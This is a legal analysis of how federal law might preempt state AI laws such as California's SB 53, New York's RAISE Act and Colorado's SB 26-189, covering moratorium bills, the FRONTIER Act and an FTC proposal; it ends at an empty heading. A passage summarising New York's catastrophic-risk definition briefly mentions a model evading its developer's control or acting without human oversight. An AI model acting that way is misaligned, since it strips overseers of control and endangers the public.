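# Federal preemption of state AI laws: express, field and conflict routes and their constitutional limits

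## How federal law displaces state law, and which state AI laws are at issue

In the United States, Congress and the states can often regulate the same conduct. Under the doctrine of federal preemption, a valid federal law displaces a state law that it expressly overrides, that regulates a field reserved to federal law, or that conflicts with it. The doctrine rests on the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes federal laws "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to them, even when their own state's constitution or statutes differ. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer written for Congress's research office, lists banking, air transport, medical devices, car safety and tobacco among the industries that preemptive federal statutes shape.

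Artificial intelligence has no such statute. The law firm Ropes & Gray counts 38 states that adopted AI legislation in 2025, a year in which Congress passed no general AI law. That year the White House and some members of Congress began trying to displace state AI laws, first with a proposed moratorium (a fixed-term ban on such laws) that the Senate struck out by 99 votes to 1, then with Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025. New bills followed in 2026. Whether any of these measures has the legal power to displace state law depends on the kind of federal act and the kind of state law it targets.

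### The three forms of preemption

Express preemption is the most straightforward route, in which Congress writes a clause into a statute specifying which state laws it displaces. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for instance, forbids state laws that relate to airline prices, routes or services. When state officials tried to enforce state guidelines on airline fare advertising, the Supreme Court held in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) that the clause displaced the guidelines.

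Field preemption does not require an express preemption clause. Courts infer it where federal regulation of a subject is so pervasive that it leaves the states no room, or where the federal interest is dominant. Nuclear safety is a standard example. Courts would find a state's own safety code for reactors preempted even if a plant could easily obey both the state and federal codes.

Courts also infer conflict preemption when nobody can obey both laws at once, or when the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that federal car-safety regulation barred a state damages claim over a missing airbag, even though the federal statute's express preemption clause did not cover the claim. Adkins and colleagues draw the lesson for legislators that a statute may displace more state law than its express clause covers,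 and this applies to anyone drafting an AI bill.

### Where courts start

All three forms of preemption depend on what Congress intended. The Supreme Court calls congressional purpose the "ultimate touchstone" and looks for it mainly in the statute's text, then in its structure and aims.

Under the presumption against preemption, courts should not read a federal law as displacing the states' historic police powers, meaning their general power to protect health, safety and welfare, unless that was the "clear and manifest purpose" of Congress (*Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator*, 1947). The Court has called the presumption a cornerstone of preemption law, but it has also decided several cases, including *Geier*, without applying it.

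In 2016 the Court went further in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust*, where it declined to apply any presumption against preemption to an express clause and said that courts should look to the clause's plain wording. Lower courts disagree about how far this ruling reaches. Adkins and colleagues cite decisions from the Fifth, Eighth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits that drop the presumption in express preemption cases, and one from the Third Circuit that keeps it for subjects the states have historically regulated. California is in the Ninth Circuit and Colorado is in the Tenth, so if Congress passed an express AI preemption clause, both states would probably have to defend their laws without the presumption.

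The presumption survives in implied preemption cases, but it is unclear how well it fits AI. Rubenstein observes in *Federalism & Algorithms* (2025) that courts apply it more readily to matters of "traditional" state concern, and that AI laws are hard to classify that way. He cites SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Protecting residents from harm is a core state concern, but a rule for the most powerful models would plainly affect national interests too. The law firm Benesch is more confident in the states' position. Its *Where AI Regulation Stands Today* (2026) argues that many state AI laws are hard to displace without an act of Congress because states have grounded them in police powers and tailored them to particular harms. That seems right for a law about hiring or lending decisions, but less obviously so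 for a law about how a company tests a model before release.

In *United States v. Locke* (2000), the Court declined to apply the presumption against preemption to state rules on maritime commerce, because the federal government had long been a significant presence there. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), it applied the presumption to drug labelling despite a century of federal regulation. It is not entirely clear how the two cases fit together, but AI has no comparable history of federal regulation. This probably favours the states, since they can argue for the presumption under either case.

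### Which federal acts can preempt

The Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal "Laws", but much of what the federal government produces does not qualify. According to Rubenstein, a federal act must be valid and must be law.

A statute meets both conditions if Congress had the constitutional power to pass it. A binding agency regulation can preempt state law with the same force, but only within the authority Congress delegated to the agency. In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), the Supreme Court held that a US Attorney General's rule could not override Oregon's law because he lacked the authority to issue it. The Court made such authority harder to establish in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), when it stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. An agency that claims power over AI under an old statute now has to persuade a judge that its reading is the best one.

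Guidance documents do not meet the second condition. The AI risk-management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards body, is voluntary, so it cannot displace state law. Executive orders generally do not meet the condition either, because they instruct federal officials and do not regulate private companies. Ropes & Gray conclude that EO 14365 has no preemptive force on its own because it is neither a statute nor a regulation that Congress authorised. The same is true of the legislative framework that the White House released on 20 March 2026. Benesch take its call for Congress to act as a sign that federal officials know they cannot displace most state regulation by themselves.

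A federal law that preempts a state law has no effect on it until someone raises preemption in court. A company can plead preemption as a defence when a state enforces its law, or can sue the responsible state official beforehand if there is a credible threat of enforcement. Until a court rules, the company has to comply, so a state AI law of doubtful validity can shape what companies do for a long time.

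### State laws on developers

The state laws in dispute bind different groups, and later arguments depend on which group a law binds. Some laws bind developers, the companies that train AI models. Others bind deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use an AI system to make decisions about people. General law (tort, consumer protection, civil rights) binds everyone and applies to AI without mentioning it.

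California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the leading developer law. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train frontier models, which the Act defines as models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce the risk of catastrophe. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents, in most cases within 15 days. The Act also protects employees who report dangers.

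New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed in kind from California's law, but amendments brought it close. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, lawmakers replaced much of the text with California's, including its definition of covered models, but kept several provisions of their own. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

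The statute's definition of "catastrophic risk" shows what kind of harm it is after. As Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) sets out, the term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm has to come about in one of a few ways:

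- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

All frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's text of the *Transparency requirements* (2026), large developers, again those with revenue above $500 million, must also "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for their frontier models. A separate section, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), forbids them to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file, which they must renew every two years. This requirement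 has no close counterpart in SB 53 and resembles a registration scheme more than a transparency rule. Because almost any commercial model operates partly in New York, it applies to companies wherever they are based.

New York is preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. It opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Other states are copying the model. An Illinois bill that passed almost unanimously borrows from both laws and, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), also requires an independent auditor to check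 whether developers follow their own policies.

### State laws on deployers

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, was among the first comprehensive state AI laws. It required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact that an AI system produces. It also called for risk-management programmes and impact assessments. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the start date moved from February 2026 to 30 June 2026, and the legislature repealed the Act before it took effect.

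Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) identifies the removal of the affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination as the central change. The new Act also drops the impact assessments. It covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision about a person, in areas such as employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and education. According to Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*, deployers must give notice before they use the technology, keep records for three years, explain their decisions in plain language, and offer correction and meaningful human review. Developers must still supply deployers with technical documentation, but most of the requirements now concern how the technology is used in decisions.

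Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the Trump administration's preemption efforts among the concerns that led Colorado to set up the committee whose recommendations became the new Act. EO 14365 had singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, on the ground that it could force models to produce false results. Colorado has now repealed the state law that drew the sharpest federal criticism, and no court ever ruled that federal law displaced it.

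SB 26-189 is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but reports about its enforcement conflict. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was on hold because of a suit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had filed in April against the earlier Act. According to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce, however, the attorney general's draft rules of 6 October keep the January date, and the department promises only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months' grace. The rulemaking papers are the better evidence, and they suggest that the law will start on time with light enforcement at first.

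### General law

Much of the state law that governs AI predates it. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a plaintiff used ordinary state liability law to sue over a recommendation algorithm that had allegedly promoted a dangerous video. Even in states that have never passed an AI bill, a lender that uses a biased model can face a civil rights claim, and a company that oversells its chatbot can face a consumer protection claim. The new AI statutes leave these older laws in place. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) reproduces a RAISE Act provision under which the Act's duties add to those in other law and do not limit any existing remedy. Similarly, the end of Colorado's special duty on algorithmic discrimination does not make such discrimination lawful.

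The division affects the legal arguments. A developer typically trains a model once for the whole country, so a state rule on training or testing is hard to keep within the state's borders, which invites objections about interstate commerce. A decision to refuse a Denver tenant an apartment is much easier to treat as Colorado's business. General law poses a drafting problem, because a few words could determine whether a federal clause that displaces state laws "regulating AI" also covers a negligence suit.

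### The missing federal statute

Federal law does not yet contain such a clause, and there is no general federal AI statute to put it in. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that members of Congress had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017, but that fewer than 30 had been enacted by May 2025. Nearly half of those enacted were provisions in spending or defence legislation, and none set up broad authority to regulate AI. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that, if enacted, would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

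Rubenstein points out that the absence of federal law cannot preempt state law. Anyone asking a court to strike down SB 53 or the Colorado Act as preempted today has to find the conflict in statutes Congress wrote for other purposes, such as the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 or the Communications Act of 1934.

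## Express preemption by Act of Congress

Congress could preempt state AI laws by passing a statute with an express preemption clause. Members have proposed several since 2025, but none has become law. Courts read such a clause by its plain wording, so a few drafting choices determine how much state law it displaces.

The reach of an express preemption clause depends partly on its verb. If the clause forbids states to "enforce" certain laws, those laws stay on the books and states can enforce them again when the ban ends. If it forbids states to "adopt" or "enact" them, it stops new legislation too. The object of the verb matters even more, since "laws regulating AI models" covers far more than "laws requiring developers to disclose catastrophic risks". A clause can also be permanent or, like a moratorium, expire after a fixed period.

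Most express preemption clauses come with a savings clause, a list of state laws that the statute leaves in force. A savings clause does not always prevent conflict preemption. The car-safety statute in *Geier* had one for common-law claims, but the airbag claim was still preempted.

The drafters also have to choose between a floor, which lets states be stricter than the federal rule, and a ceiling, which does not. Food labelling, for example, has a ceiling. Congress wrote strict national rules on nutrition labels and let states enforce them but not change them, according to *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025).

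### The moratorium and the defence bill

Congress's first attempt to expressly preempt state AI laws was section 43201(c) of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 budget bill. The section barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems" (quoted in Hung 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*). The bill defined automated decision systems broadly enough to include software that scores job or loan applicants, so the ban covered laws on deployers as well as developers.

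Hung writes that the section cut off new state laws as well as existing ones. That was its practical effect, but because the text said "enforce", a state could still have passed an AI law and waited for the ban to expire. The section's exceptions let states keep enforcing some laws, including general laws that treated AI the same as comparable non-AI systems and provisions that carried criminal penalties. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 22 May 2025 by a single vote.

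In the Senate, a budget bill of this type may contain only provisions that affect federal spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to $500 million in new money for BEAD, the $42.45 billion federal broadband grant programme. A state would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws only if it wanted a share of the new money. This made the Senate version a condition on a grant, not really preemption, and courts test such conditions under different rules.

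Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn then negotiated a compromise that cut the period to five years and exempted laws on matters such as children's online safety, provided they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. That condition could have denied the exemption to many of the laws it was meant to cover. Blackburn withdrew her support and moved to strike the whole provision, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so on 1 July 2025.

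House Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass preemption by adding it to the annual defence bill, but they could not find the votes. In early December Majority Leader Steve Scalise said that they would look for another bill to carry it, and the final defence bill had no preemption clause. President Trump signed EO 14365 within days. Blackburn did not oppose preemption itself. On 19 December she published a summary of a bill that would put the executive order into statute as "one rulebook" for AI, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

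### The bills of 2026

EO 14365 also directed White House officials to draft a preemption proposal for Congress that would leave in place state laws on child safety and on a state's own purchase and use of AI. The resulting recommendations came out on 20 March 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that they called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The main House bill also included both exceptions.

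That bill began as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. It differed from the moratorium in two ways. It would have displaced only state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and it came with federal duties for developers of frontier models. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) sorts state laws into three groups:

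- Laws to "federalize": California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, whose requirements would become national standards.
- Laws to preempt: California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of its SB 942, on watermarking AI-generated content.
- Laws to preserve: rules on what happens once a model is deployed, general laws such as civil rights and privacy law, and common-law claims, including product liability.

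It is unclear what "federalize" would have meant for California's power to enforce SB 53. The FAQ says that state attorneys general would help enforce the federal standards, which suggests that they would have enforced those instead of their own states' standards. The preemption would have ended after three years, to make Congress return to the subject. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft text that Trahan's office posted, put the same three-year limit on its rules for independent auditors.

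Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The consumer group Public Knowledge objected that the preemption clause would stop states from passing even light transparency rules. After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors narrowed the clause and Public Knowledge came to support the bill, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*.

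The new version, the *FRONTIER Act* (House of Representatives, 2026), became H.R. 9925 on 23 July. Under its preemption clause, section 9(b), no state may "adopt or enforce" any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three subject areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing, and incident reporting. The bill goes further than the June draft in that section 9 has no expiry date, but it displaces fewer kinds of law.

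The savings clause in section 9(c) protects general laws that do not target AI developers, rules on how deployers use AI, laws that protect minors, and rules on state procurement. Unlike the FAQ for the June draft, the clause does not mention common-law claims by name. An ordinary negligence suit probably counts as general law, because the Supreme Court has often read the word "requirements" in preemption clauses to include common-law duties.

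The savings clause in section 9(c), however, begins "Nothing in this section" rather than "Nothing in this Act", so it does not limit section 5. That section gives licensed auditors immunity from state and federal suits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, unless the victim can prove wilful misconduct. It would therefore bar a family's state-law negligence claim against an auditor over such a catastrophe.

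LegiScan's bill-tracking entry *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. On 19 November Trahan published a new summary that changes section 9(b) to "floor preemption", which would keep state laws in force if they are more protective than the bill. Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that the full text was still unpublished. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs.

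The change directly affects the industry's main demand. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued at a conference on 1 December that the real question is whether the country has a "harmonized national approach". A floor does not provide one, because each state can still add its own requirements. On the same panel, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave direct clashes to ordinary conflict preemption. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year ban because "three years is a lifetime in AI". That limit comes from the June draft. Under section 9 as introduced, the ban would last until Congress repealed it.

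Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a separate draft in the Senate. Stan, citing Reuters, reports that it would also let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. No text had been published in September, so it was impossible to tell which state laws the draft would override.

### Three clauses applied to two state laws

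The three main proposals would have very different effects on California's SB 53, a developer law, and Colorado's SB 26-189, a deployer law.

| Federal clause | California's SB 53 | Colorado's SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium (House version) | Mostly unenforceable for ten years | Unenforceable for ten years |
| Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Publication and incident-reporting duties at risk, with no end date; employee protections stay | Stays in force |
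| Floor, as in Trahan's November summary | Stays in force where it is more protective than the federal rule | Stays in force |

The moratorium is the easy case because its clause named both AI models, which SB 53 regulates, and automated decision systems, which SB 26-189 regulates. California might have argued that SB 53's protections for employees who report dangers regulate employment, not AI. Colorado would have had no similar argument for the core of its law, though it could still have brought ordinary discrimination cases against employers who used AI.

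How section 9(b) affects SB 53 depends on the meaning of "new". SB 53's duties to publish a safety framework and report incidents fall within the listed subject areas. But if "new" means "created after this Act", SB 53 is not preempted, because it has been in force since January 2026. If it means "beyond what this Act requires", California could keep enforcing the duties that match federal ones and would lose the rest. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office points to a third result, because it identifies SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets.

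California would have a decent textual argument. The savings clause refers to "substantive obligations" without the word "new", which implies that "new" adds something to the meaning of section 9(b). But a clause that spared every existing frontier law would defeat its sponsors' stated purpose, and California would probably have to argue without the presumption against preemption. A judge could reasonably rule either way, and the drafters could remove the doubt by naming a date. SB 53's employee protections would survive on any reading, since they fall outside all three subject areas.

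Section 9(b) does not preempt Colorado's SB 26-189. The law requires developers to give deployers technical documentation, but that documentation concerns decisions about jobs, housing and the like, not catastrophic risk, so section 9(b) does not reach it. Colorado therefore does not need the savings clause, even if the documentation requirement might seem to forfeit its protection, which covers rules on deployers provided that they impose no substantive obligations on developers concerning "model development, training, evaluation, or release".

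A floor would not preempt Colorado's law, for the same reason. SB 53 is harder to judge because it is unclear what counts as "more protective". The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits, which SB 53 does not. But the Act defines a large developer partly by AI development spending of at least $1 billion over three years, while SB 53 uses annual revenue of more than $500 million. A company with high revenue and modest AI spending could therefore be a large developer under SB 53 but not under the federal bill. SB 53 would then be weaker on audits but stricter on coverage, and a court would need to know whether to compare the two laws as a whole or duty by duty. This would matter little in most cases, because a developer can comply with both.

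### Whether Congress can ban state laws without a federal rule

The main constitutional objection to a moratorium comes from the anti-commandeering rule, under which Congress may regulate people and firms but may not order states to legislate or to refrain from legislating. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the Supreme Court applied this rule to strike down a 1992 statute that forbade states to authorise sports betting and so kept New Jersey from lifting its own ban. The Court rejected the sports leagues' argument that the statute was ordinary preemption. It held that a valid preemption clause must rest on a power that the Constitution gives Congress and must be best read as regulating private actors, not states.

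Congress can regulate AI under its power over interstate commerce, because companies sell models across the whole country. But the 2025 moratorium did not obviously regulate anyone except the states. It put no duty on any AI company and set no federal standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins read the case law as forbidding such a measure. They argue that Congress may bar states from legislating in a field only if it also creates a federal scheme that regulates the private actors in it.

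Hung raises a broader objection under the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. Part of this objection is that the moratorium applied whether or not a state law conflicted with federal law. The objection from *Murphy* is serious, but this part of the broader objection seems weak because express preemption has never required a conflict.

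Supporters of a moratorium can draw a good reply from *Murphy* itself. The Airline Deregulation Act is also worded as an order to states, so the Court had to explain why it was valid. The Court said that the phrasing does not matter and that, in substance, the Act gives airlines a federal right to set their own fares and routes, "subject only to certain (federal) constraints". A moratorium could likewise be read as giving companies a right to build and use AI free of state AI rules. The sports-betting statute could not be read that way, because it gave no one a right to take bets.

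On this comparison, the moratorium looks more like the airline statute than the betting one, and Fu and Phillips-Robins probably state the rule too strongly. In *Murphy*, the Court treated granting a right to private firms as a way of regulating them. It is still unclear how substantial the "(federal) constraints" on those firms must be. After deregulation, airlines still faced federal safety rules and a federal ban on unfair practices written for their industry. Under the moratorium, AI companies would have faced only general federal law, such as the consumer protection and civil rights statutes. A court that thought this was enough would uphold the moratorium. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which is still in force, offers some support because it bars states from taxing internet access and puts no federal tax or rule in place of theirs.

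The FRONTIER Act is much easier to defend constitutionally because it places detailed duties on private developers. It also lets state attorneys general choose whether to receive reports and help enforce the Act, so it does not conscript state officials to run a federal programme, which Congress may not do.

The bill's preemption clause covers more developers than its federal duties do. The duties apply only to developers who have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, but section 9(d) defines an AI developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, unless they are solely a deployer. The incident-reporting category covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whether or not it is a frontier model. A state might therefore be unable to make a small chatbot company report a security breach under a new AI law, even though the bill would not require a report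 either. For that company the bill works like a moratorium, and the bill's defenders would need the airline argument to justify it. Limiting section 9 to frontier developers would close this gap.

Fu and Phillips-Robins also argue from history against banning state AI laws without setting federal rules. They find that, for technologies from nuclear power to genetically modified food, Congress does not typically preempt state law without a federal replacement and rarely preempts a whole policy area. When Vermont's labelling law for genetically modified food took effect in 2016, Congress displaced it within a month but put a weaker national labelling rule in its place. When Congress overrode state limits on car emissions in 1967, it kept federal standards and let California seek a waiver.

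This history lends the legal objection only modest support. Congress may have replaced state rules because a bill could not pass otherwise, not because it thought the Constitution required it. The Supreme Court sometimes treats a law's novelty as a sign of a constitutional problem, so more precedents would help a moratorium's defenders. But one of the study's own examples supports them. In 1978 Congress reduced its regulation of airlines and barred the states from regulating in its place, and the Court approved that statute in *Murphy*.

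## Field and conflict preemption inferred from existing federal law

Until Congress passes an AI preemption clause, preemption challenges to state AI laws have to rely on field or conflict preemption. Field preemption fits AI poorly because federal law regulates so little of it. Conflict preemption requires only a conflict between a state law and a federal one. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement that relies on conflict preemption.

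### Field preemption

Both grounds for field preemption, pervasive federal regulation and a dominant federal interest, come from *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator*, a dispute over grain warehouses. Congress had made federal licensing of the warehouses exclusive, and the Supreme Court held that Illinois could not apply its own rules to federally licensed warehouses on any matter the federal act regulated.

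Once Congress occupies a field, a state cannot even copy the federal rules. Arizona made it a state crime to violate federal immigrant registration requirements. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Arizona v. United States* (2012), because in an occupied field "even complementary state regulation is impermissible".

The reach of field preemption depends largely on how broadly courts define the field. In *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1983), the Court accepted that federal law occupied the field of nuclear safety but upheld a California law that halted new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. California's reason was economic, since a plant with nowhere to put its spent fuel might have to shut down or become very expensive to run. States had long decided whether they needed a power plant and what it should cost, and Congress had left them that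 power. A year later, in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee*, the Court held that federal law did not bar punitive damages under state law for plutonium contamination. So even if federal law occupied the field of AI safety, a state could probably still refuse a data centre because of its electricity demand, and injured people might still be able to sue.

Federal law does not come close to occupying that field. No federal statute requires a licence to train or sell an AI model, as one does to build or run a commercial nuclear reactor. Existing consumer protection law does not occupy the field either. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank that favours uniform federal AI policy, points out that courts have not read the FTC Act as occupying the field of consumer protection. *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority Is Limited*, published by Tech Policy Press, notes that every state has its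 own consumer protection laws and that the FTC often works with states on enforcement.

A challenger might do better to argue that the federal interest in the most powerful models is dominant. National security is plainly a federal concern, and the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), writing to the FTC for 21 attorneys general, mentions that the federal administration delayed the release of certain models because they could uncover cybersecurity vulnerabilities. But in the immigration cases the Court relied on a detailed registration statute as well as the federal interest in foreign affairs, and a few interventions over particular models are not a comparable scheme.

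According to a commentary from the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, a bill from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell would allow agencies to occupy the field by giving a statutory basis to a federal centre for voluntary AI standards. This seems wrong, because voluntary standards do not bind anyone and so cannot amount to pervasive regulation. An agency also cannot easily occupy a field by writing many rules. In *Hillsborough County v. Automated Medical Laboratories* (1985), the Court let a Florida county regulate blood plasma centres despite detailed federal regulations, and said that it was even more reluctant to infer preemption from comprehensive regulations than from comprehensive statutes.

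A defender of the claim could reply that by choosing voluntary standards, Congress would be rejecting mandatory ones, including those of the states. The Court rejected a similar argument in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), holding that the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards on motorboats, after considering it, did not preempt a state-law claim over a missing guard. The Young–Cantwell bill could still matter if a later Congress made the centre's standards binding, but the preemption would then come from the later statute.

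### Impossibility

Courts apply a strict test for whether it is impossible to obey both state and federal law. In *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963), federal rules used picking dates, sizes and weights to decide when Florida avocados were mature, while California excluded avocados with less than 8 per cent oil. Some avocados that passed the federal test failed California's. The Court still found it possible to comply with both, because growers could leave the fruit on the tree until it met both standards.

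In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a Vermont jury had found that a label did not warn strongly enough about one way of injecting a drug. The manufacturer argued that it could not change the label without federal approval, but the defence failed because federal rules let it strengthen a warning first and seek approval afterwards. Makers of generic drugs won on the same issue in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) because federal law required their labels to match the brand-name label. The Court asked whether the company could do what state law required "independently", without first getting the federal government to act.

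### Obstacle preemption

A state law can also conflict with federal law even when a company could obey both. In *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941), Pennsylvania required adult immigrants to register every year and carry a state identity card. Congress had created a single national registration system with no such card, partly to protect law-abiding immigrants from intrusive policing. The Court held that Pennsylvania's law was an obstacle to "the full purposes and objectives of Congress".

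*Geier v. American Honda* applied the same idea to airbags. Honda could have satisfied both state and federal law by fitting them, but a state duty to do so would have defeated the Department of Transportation's plan, which deliberately let carmakers choose among several restraint systems and phase them in. The Court later limited this ruling in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011). It allowed a claim over a type of seat belt, even though the federal regulation gave carmakers a choice of belts, because preserving that choice was not a significant aim of the regulation.

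Recent decisions have made obstacle preemption harder to establish. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), Kansas had convicted three immigrants of using other people's Social Security numbers on tax forms for their jobs. They argued that such prosecutions could upset federal enforcement priorities. The Court rejected this argument, and Justice Samuel Alito wrote in its opinion that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, "not the criminal law enforcement priorities or preferences of federal officers".

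Justice Clarence Thomas would abandon obstacle preemption altogether. He argued in *Wyeth* that it lets judges strike down state laws based on purposes they attribute to Congress, when only the text of a statute has passed both houses and gone to the president. He repeated the objection in *Garcia*, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch. A year earlier, in *Virginia Uranium v. Warren*, Gorsuch had written for three justices that courts must look for any preemptive purpose in a statute's "text and structure". Obstacle preemption is still good law, but a challenger to a state AI law now needs more than a general federal policy in favour of AI.

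### The FTC's argument

The FTC's proposal bases its claim of conflict on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC argues that users expect AI systems to aim for accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers its system towards some other goal deceives them. On this view, a state law that leads companies to do this conflicts with Section 5, and federal law displaces it.

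EO 14365 ordered the FTC to issue a statement on the subject. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), dated 1 July, appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July as a proposal, with comments due by 31 July. The agency does not appear to have issued a final version. The FTC (2026) announced that it had voted 2–0 to publish the proposal and gave Colorado's AI Act as its example of a state law that pushes companies to alter their models' output.

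### What users expect

To prove deception, the FTC must identify a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Here, the representation is AI companies' marketing. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC assumes that companies have promised, explicitly and implicitly, output that "faithfully and accurately achieves users' stated objectives".

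In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026), a former head of the FTC's policy planning office, argues that marketing slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" are puffery, meaning boasts that consumers do not take literally. If the FTC thinks people read a definite promise into them, its 1983 policy on deception requires evidence, such as consumer surveys, for each company's claims. The FTC cites a report that users accept more than 90 per cent of AI answers without checking them. Sayyed replies that this may show people rely on AI, but not what they believe about how companies train it.

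ICLE adds that the major providers' terms of service warn users about inaccurate answers. But the FTC says that "hallucinations", the false statements that models produce because of technical limits, do not in themselves raise a Section 5 problem. The warnings therefore give the companies limited help, because they cover errors and do not tell users that a developer has given its chatbot a hidden goal.

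The better objection is that users expect companies to obey the law. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) makes this point about anti-discrimination rules, citing a poll in which 75 per cent of people wanted companies to prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. The poll is weak evidence, because people can want a rule without believing that companies already follow it. But an employer who buys software to screen applicants surely expects to be able to use it legally. The attorneys general go further and suggest that selling a hiring tool that rejects older applicants could itself be deceptive if the seller offers it as a lawful way to screen.

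### When steering is deceptive

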